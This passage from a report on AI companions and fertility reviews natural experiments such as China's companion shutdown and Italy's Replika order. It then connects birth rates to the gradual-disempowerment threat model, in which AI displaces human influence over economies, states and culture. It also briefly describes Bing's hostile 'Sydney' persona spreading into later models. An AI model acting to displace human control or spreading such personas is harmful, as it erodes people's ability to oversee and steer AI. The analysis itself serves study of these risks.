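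Public figures also don't show how many people lost an AI partner. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June 2026, but that includes everyone who used it for homework or recipes. Suppose 2 percent of young adults had an AI partner on one of these services and half of them found a replacement. The shutdown would then have reduced use by one percentage point, and births would rise by 0.15 percent under the central assumptions. Detecting that increase would take about 7 million births in each group, but China has only about 8 million a year in total.

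Following individual users would work better. Researchers could compare Doubao users who lost an AI partner with similar people who had used only the assistant, and see whether the two groups differed in how often they later dated or moved in with someone. But the company's records of the characters were due to become unrecoverable after 15 October 2026. A study starting now would have to rely on what users saved and remember, and the most attached users probably saved the most.

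### Italy and Replika in 2023

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italians' personal data, mainly because of risks to children (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, 2023). The company blocked access from Italy, and on 22 June the authority suspended the order, subject to conditions. The service was still closed in mid-July, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

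The order was unrelated to births, which makes it in one respect a better natural experiment than a policy aimed at families. But its effect on births would be far too small to see. The company said Italians were a minimal proportion of its users. Even if one young Italian in 500 had a Replika partner and lost it permanently, the central assumptions imply about 110 more births a year. Italy has roughly 380,000 births a year, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 600.

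Neighbouring countries would also make a poor comparison, because Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide in the same month. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. No similar shift occurred at the same time of year in 2022 or after another update. This is good evidence that the change upset users, but it doesn't show whether they began to look for human partners. They also had only about seven weeks to do so, because the company restored the feature for existing users on 24 March.

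The company offered the feature back only to users who had joined before 1 February, which allows a better comparison. People who signed up on 31 January were probably very similar to those who signed up on 1 February, since neither group could have known about the coming change. If the company shared its records, researchers could ask both groups whether they had since found a partner. But the comparison would cover only a few days of new users, some of whom would have soon quit or moved to other apps, so it might include too few people to detect anything but a large effect.

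### Age limits and random trials

Researchers could also use age limits, such as China's ban on virtual partners for under-18s, to compare people just below and just above the limit. But much else changes at 18, including school, work and where people live, and some minors get around the limit by registering with an adult's identity number. People just below the limit also soon turn 18, so it might delay their AI romances by a year without affecting births much.

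Laws on AI companions differ between American states, so researchers could compare birth rates across state borders. California already requires companion services to remind known minors to take breaks, and new laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. Just Security notes that these laws focus on suicide, sexual content and the protection of minors. They leave adults' romances with AI largely unregulated, so they should have little effect on births to adults. Companies might also change their products nationwide, which would remove the difference between states.

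Random assignment would avoid most of these problems. A company could offer better memory or a more realistic voice to a random half of the adults who agree to take part, then follow both halves for several years. This would measure the effect of having a better companion rather than the effect of having one. Researchers could also give free subscriptions to a random group of interested single people. A one-year trial would need at least the 3,200 people per group estimated earlier, and more if some people ignored the offer or some in the other group bought subscriptions. Encouraging lonely people to use something that might keep them single also raises an ethical problem.

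In countries with population registers, such as Finland, researchers could ask participants for permission to link their trial data to later records of cohabitation and births. Researchers could then still follow people who stop answering surveys, whose lives may have changed most.

### What would change before births

If companions displace partners, people's use of time should change first and births much later. These delays are rough estimates, with the dates they imply for China's shutdown:

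| Outcome | Likely delay | After China's shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Time with companions and other people | Days to weeks | July–August 2026 |
| Dating and sex | 1–6 months | August 2026–January 2027 |
| Moving in with a partner | 6 months–2 years | January 2027–July 2028 |
| Births to existing couples | From 9 months | From April 2027 |
| Marriage | 1–3 years | July 2027–July 2029 |
| Births to new couples | 2–5 years | July 2028–July 2031 |
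| Completed fertility | 15–25 years | 2040s |

The order in which behaviors change helps test the explanation. If people who lose an AI companion just watch more videos, there is little reason to expect more couples or births later. If births change within a year but dating and cohabitation don't, the cause is probably something other than a shortage of partners, such as couples having sex more or less often.

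Earlier outcomes are also easier to measure. A trial with a few hundred people could detect a moderate change in time spent with friends, while a trial measuring births would need tens of thousands. But an early change may not last. Someone who goes on more dates after losing access to a chatbot may still be single three years later, so researchers would need to follow the same people at least until they had time to form lasting partnerships.

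## Lower fertility and the gradual loss of human influence

A small fall in births could matter more if it were part of a larger process in which people lose control of their societies. In a gradual disempowerment scenario, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any AI system having to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the best-known case for this scenario but doesn't discuss birth rates, so the links to births below are this report's own.

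### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states mostly provide what people want. One is that people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that these institutions can't run without people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so companies make things that workers want to buy. In the US, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments, even dictatorships, need police officers who will follow orders. They also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and grant them rights.

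AI could end this dependence. If machines do most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose business to those that don't, and governments will face similar pressure from rival states. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would resemble an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't rely on their taxes.

People could use one institution to fix the problems in another, but Kulveit and colleagues think this may only shift the problems between them. If a government shares out the profits of AI, citizens get an income but come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. Couples deciding whether to have children would have to trust that income to last, and citizens without economic leverage could do little to protect it.

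In the milder outcome, people stay rich but control less and less. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, and humanity might die out. The cause would then be losing a competition for resources rather than having too few children.

### Ageing, robots and births

Low fertility could reinforce itself if a shortage of workers led companies to automate and automation then lowered births further. Good evidence supports the first step. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) compared countries between 1993 and 2014. Where the ratio of people over 56 to those aged 21 to 55 rose by 10 percentage points more than elsewhere, companies installed 1.6 more robots per 1,000 workers. The average increase over the period was 3 robots per 1,000 workers. By 2014 South Korea had 19.7 robots per 1,000 industrial workers, and the United States had 8.4.

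Automation could also affect a country's age structure by attracting or driving away migrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used past birth rates as an instrumental variable and found much the same result. Their explanation is that younger and middle-aged workers do most of the manual factory work, so when these workers become scarce, their labour gets more expensive and robots become a better investment.

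The second half of the loop is much weaker, because Italy is the only country studied where robots clearly lowered the total fertility rate (TFR). Even with the Italian estimate, the loop soon fades. If a country's TFR fell permanently from 1.6 to 1.5 and everyone lived to 85, the ratio of older to younger adults would eventually rise by about 8 percentage points, which implies about 1.25 more robots per 1,000 workers. In Italy, that many robots would lower the TFR by about 0.015. The first fall of 0.1 would therefore lead to a second of 0.015 and a third of about 0.002, for a total of roughly 0.12. Each round also takes decades, because a child who isn't born today would not have started work until the 2040s.

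The best objection to this link is that it concerns robots, and AI mostly does other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no effect of ageing on the use of computers. In their model, older workers specialise in support jobs outside production, so an ageing workforce has relatively more people for those jobs and companies have less reason to automate them. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are support jobs of this kind. Also, when robots fill vacancies that no one is available to take, young adults don't lose their jobs to them, so couples have less reason to put off having children.

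### Would a state that needs fewer citizens support families?

Governments pay for schools, childcare and parental leave partly because children grow up to pay taxes. In a hypothetical example, a citizen costs the government $400,000 over a lifetime and pays $500,000 in tax, so each birth improves the budget by $100,000. If AI takes over most jobs and the citizen pays only $150,000, each birth costs the budget $250,000. Taxes on AI companies may make the government richer than before, but it would still save money when fewer children are born.

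This argument extends what Kulveit and colleagues say about education and political rights to family policy. Governments may never have helped families mainly because they needed future taxpayers, which weakens the argument. A baby pays hardly any income tax for about twenty years, and few politicians plan that far ahead, but parents vote at the next election. As long as elections decide who governs, parents can demand childcare whether or not the government needs their children's future taxes.

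Alaska's dividend shows that a government with oil money can be generous to families. But Alaska is a democratic state in a democratic country, so it is weak evidence of how a dictatorship funded by AI would behave.

Even if governments did withdraw support, births might not fall much, because cash payments have mostly affected the timing of births. Losing free schools or health care could harm children more than it reduces births.

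### Cultures that need no descendants

Kulveit and colleagues mention AI partners as one reason people will let AI into their culture. Most people can't get unlimited affection, patience and understanding from other humans, and AI can supply something like it cheaply. They note that people already have AI romantic partners and that some users are trying to reduce the stigma. In their milder scenario, AI companions commonly replace colleagues, advisers, therapists and lovers. They don't consider this obviously bad in itself, but they think it would leave people less able to influence how their culture develops.

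Their argument about harmful cultures is more closely related to births. They treat ideas and customs as somewhat like living organisms that spread from person to person. Some benefit the people who adopt them and others exploit those people, but all have needed human hosts. This limited how much harm a culture could do, because one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, for example, a celibate Christian sect with several thousand members in nineteenth-century America, have almost died out.

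AI could remove this limit by creating ideas and passing them on without human followers. An early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some of those models now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

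People in a culture that prefers AI partners would probably have few children. In the past, such a culture would have shrunk with each generation. But if chatbots kept introducing other people's children to it, the culture could last as long as there were children to recruit.

But small-family cultures have always spread by persuasion as well as by descent. Globo's soap operas spread the idea of a small family to Brazilian women who had grown up in large ones, and the celibate Shakers survived for generations on converts. AI might recruit people more effectively. However, today's AI companions are easier to get rid of than a human tradition, as the removal of user-made characters from three large Chinese chatbot services showed.

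### How fast populations shrink

A population with a constant TFR below replacement eventually shrinks at a steady rate. If generations are 30 years apart and migration is ignored, each generation is TFR ÷ 2.1 times the size of the last, so the population halves every

30 × ln 2 ÷ ln(2.1 ÷ TFR) years

| TFR | Years to halve |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 135 |
| 1.6 | 76 |
| 1.588 | 74 |
| 1.5 | 62 |
| 1.0 | 28 |
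| 0.8 | 22 |

In the central estimate, AI companions lower the TFR by 0.012, from 1.6 to 1.588, so the population would halve about two years sooner. Real populations shrink more slowly at first because the large generations born earlier are still alive.

AI changes much faster than human populations do. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that a human generation takes decades, while future AI systems that design their own successors could go through several generations in minutes. Forecasts of human disempowerment also tend to have short timelines. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 40 percent chance that humanity will cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction.

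On that timetable, low fertility could not be a cause. A child born in January 2027 will be 13 at the start of 2040, so a fall in births that began now would not reduce the number of adult workers or voters by then. Births might still fall as a symptom, if AI partners and lost jobs kept people from starting families. But a falling birth rate would be a poor warning sign, because births had already been falling for about fifteen years when ChatGPT appeared. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are, which would show a change much sooner.

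If disempowerment took a century or more, population decline would have time to contribute. But in their argument, people have influence because institutions need them, and this doesn't depend much on how many people there are. A company that needs no workers can ignore ten billion people as easily as five billion. If companies still need workers, a shortage gives each worker more bargaining power. Low fertility could therefore slow the loss of influence, unless the shortage makes companies automate sooner.

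### Will larger families restore growth?

Halving times hold only if fertility stays low for generations, and some researchers think natural selection will prevent that. People from large families tend to have slightly more children, and large families contribute more than their share of the next generation.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, built this into the United Nations' population model. For countries where fertility has already fallen, they used an equation from animal breeding:

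rise in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average size of the family that children grow up in, and h² is the share of the variation in family size that comes from genes. If one woman has one child and another has three, f is 2. But three of the four children grow up in the larger family, so θ is 2.5.

Collins and Page set h² at 0.3 and assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes θ always equal to f + 1. Fertility then rises by 0.3 children per generation, or 0.01 a year, whatever level it starts from. A country with a TFR of 1.6 would return to replacement in 50 years. They projected a European TFR of 2.46 by the end of the century, compared with 1.83 in the standard model, and a world population of 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

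By this equation, the median total fertility rate in the OECD should have risen from 1.71 in 2007 to about 1.87 in 2023, but it fell to 1.44. Selection may still have been raising fertility while stronger forces lowered it. Collins and Page allow for this, and list robotics, AI and very attractive virtual reality among the developments that could make their forecast wrong. They add that such a technology would have to be unlike earlier ones, because a growing share of the population descends from people who kept having children despite those earlier technologies.

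The assumed inheritance of fertility also looks too strong. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* found that each additional sibling is associated with having about 4 percent more children. For someone who would otherwise have 1.6 children, that is about 0.06 more children, compared with the 0.3 in the equation. If fertility rose by 4 percent per generation, it would take about 200 years to return from 1.6 to 2.1. The 4 percent also includes the effect of upbringing, so genes alone probably contribute less.

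Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that a population can shrink even if some groups have large families. In the simplest version of their model, nobody joins the high-fertility group from outside. If women in the group have F daughters each and a share p of those daughters go on to have large families too, the group shrinks whenever

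p × F < 1

With a replacement level of 2.1 children per woman, a group that averages three children per woman has to keep 70 percent of them to avoid shrinking. A group that averages four has to keep 53 percent, and one that averages six has to keep only 35 percent.

In their example, women in the high-fertility group have an average of 1.2 daughters, 80 percent of whom stay in the group. Other women have an average of 0.33 daughters, 25 percent of whom join it. The population shrinks by only about 1.3 percent per generation, so it would take more than 1,500 years to halve. The example shows that decline is possible, but not that it would be fast.

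Their evidence on real groups is more persuasive. Among women born between the 1950s and the 1980s, the number of children by age 30 fell in 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries, and in all 16 of the groups they divided Indian women into. Among both religious and non-religious Americans, women born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children over their lifetimes than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who were religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019.

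A small group with high fertility could still change the outcome. Suppose 1 percent of a population belongs to a group that averages six children per woman, and 80 percent of those children stay in the group, while everyone else, including those who leave, averages 1.6 children per woman.

| Years from now | Size of the new generation (today = 100) | Share in the high-fertility group |
|---|---|---|
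| 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 30 | 78 | 3% |
| 60 | 64 | 8% |
| 90 | 60 | 20% |
| 120 | 71 | 39% |
| 150 | 111 | 56% |

The population shrinks for about a century and then grows again. If the group kept only 30 percent of its children, it would shrink too. Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews are one example of a high-fertility group, with more than seven children per woman in recent decades. It is less clear whether such a group can stay that fertile for 150 years, and Arenberg and colleagues have the better evidence on that question. They are right that renewed growth is not guaranteed, but neither is permanent decline.

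AI could affect the result by changing how many children leave the group they were born into. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model in which low fertility lasts only if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up the creation of new cultural forms, which could keep supplying such lifestyles. A group that kept AI out of its homes might lose fewer of its children, and its share of the population would grow.

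More descendants might not bring such a group more influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible future for human culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce more elaborate art than ever but remain marginal in the states where they live. A large population that refused to use AI could be similarly marginal if AI ran the economy around it.

### Economic growth with fewer people

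Population decline might also weaken people's position by making them poorer. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses a model in which people produce ideas and ideas raise everyone's income. A shrinking population produces fewer new ideas each year, until growth stops. In the simplest version, income per person ends up at

today's income × e<sup>g/η</sup>

where g is the current growth rate of income per person and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. If both are 1 percent a year, income rises to 2.7 times today's level and then stays there while the population dwindles towards zero. Jones calls this the Empty Planet. If new ideas also get harder to find, as studies of research productivity suggest, income ends up only 60 to 90 percent higher than today.

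In the version where ideas get harder to find, Jones says that knowledge would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level. His formula gives those figures for a population that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, and about 50 to 75 years for the 1 percent used above.

Software that does research would change the result, because new ideas would no longer depend on the number of people. In the same version of the model, income grows about a third as fast as the number of researchers, so 1 percent annual growth requires about 3 percent more researchers every year. A shrinking population can't provide them for long, but software can be copied for the cost of the computers it runs on. Jones acknowledges that AI could keep living standards rising as the population falls.

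That would remove the main economic danger of low fertility. In the model, public support for larger families is justified because each additional person produces ideas that benefit everyone else. If AI produces the ideas, this justification weakens, and so does the need for future taxpayers. People also might not benefit from the growth. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows rapidly by the usual measures while most of its output goes into building and running more AI.

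### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out how societies respond to new technology. He objects that in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback makes things worse and people do nothing to stop it. People have organised against technologies that threatened them, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ. Fear of advanced AI could set off a political upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

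He applies the same reasoning to family life. Some people will become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI is intruding on their relationships and turn against it. A trend towards AI partners could therefore stall or reverse.

The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and propose regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms that protect human influence. They doubt these measures will last, because companies and countries that hold back may lose to those that don't. Jedlička doesn't show when resistance would overcome such competition, and he concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt.

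International competition is a weaker argument against limiting AI partners than against limiting AI workers. A country that bans AI from its offices or army may fall behind its rivals. A country that restricts AI girlfriends and boyfriends loses some revenue and annoys their users, but gives up little economic or military power. China, which is competing hard to lead in AI, has already limited companion services.
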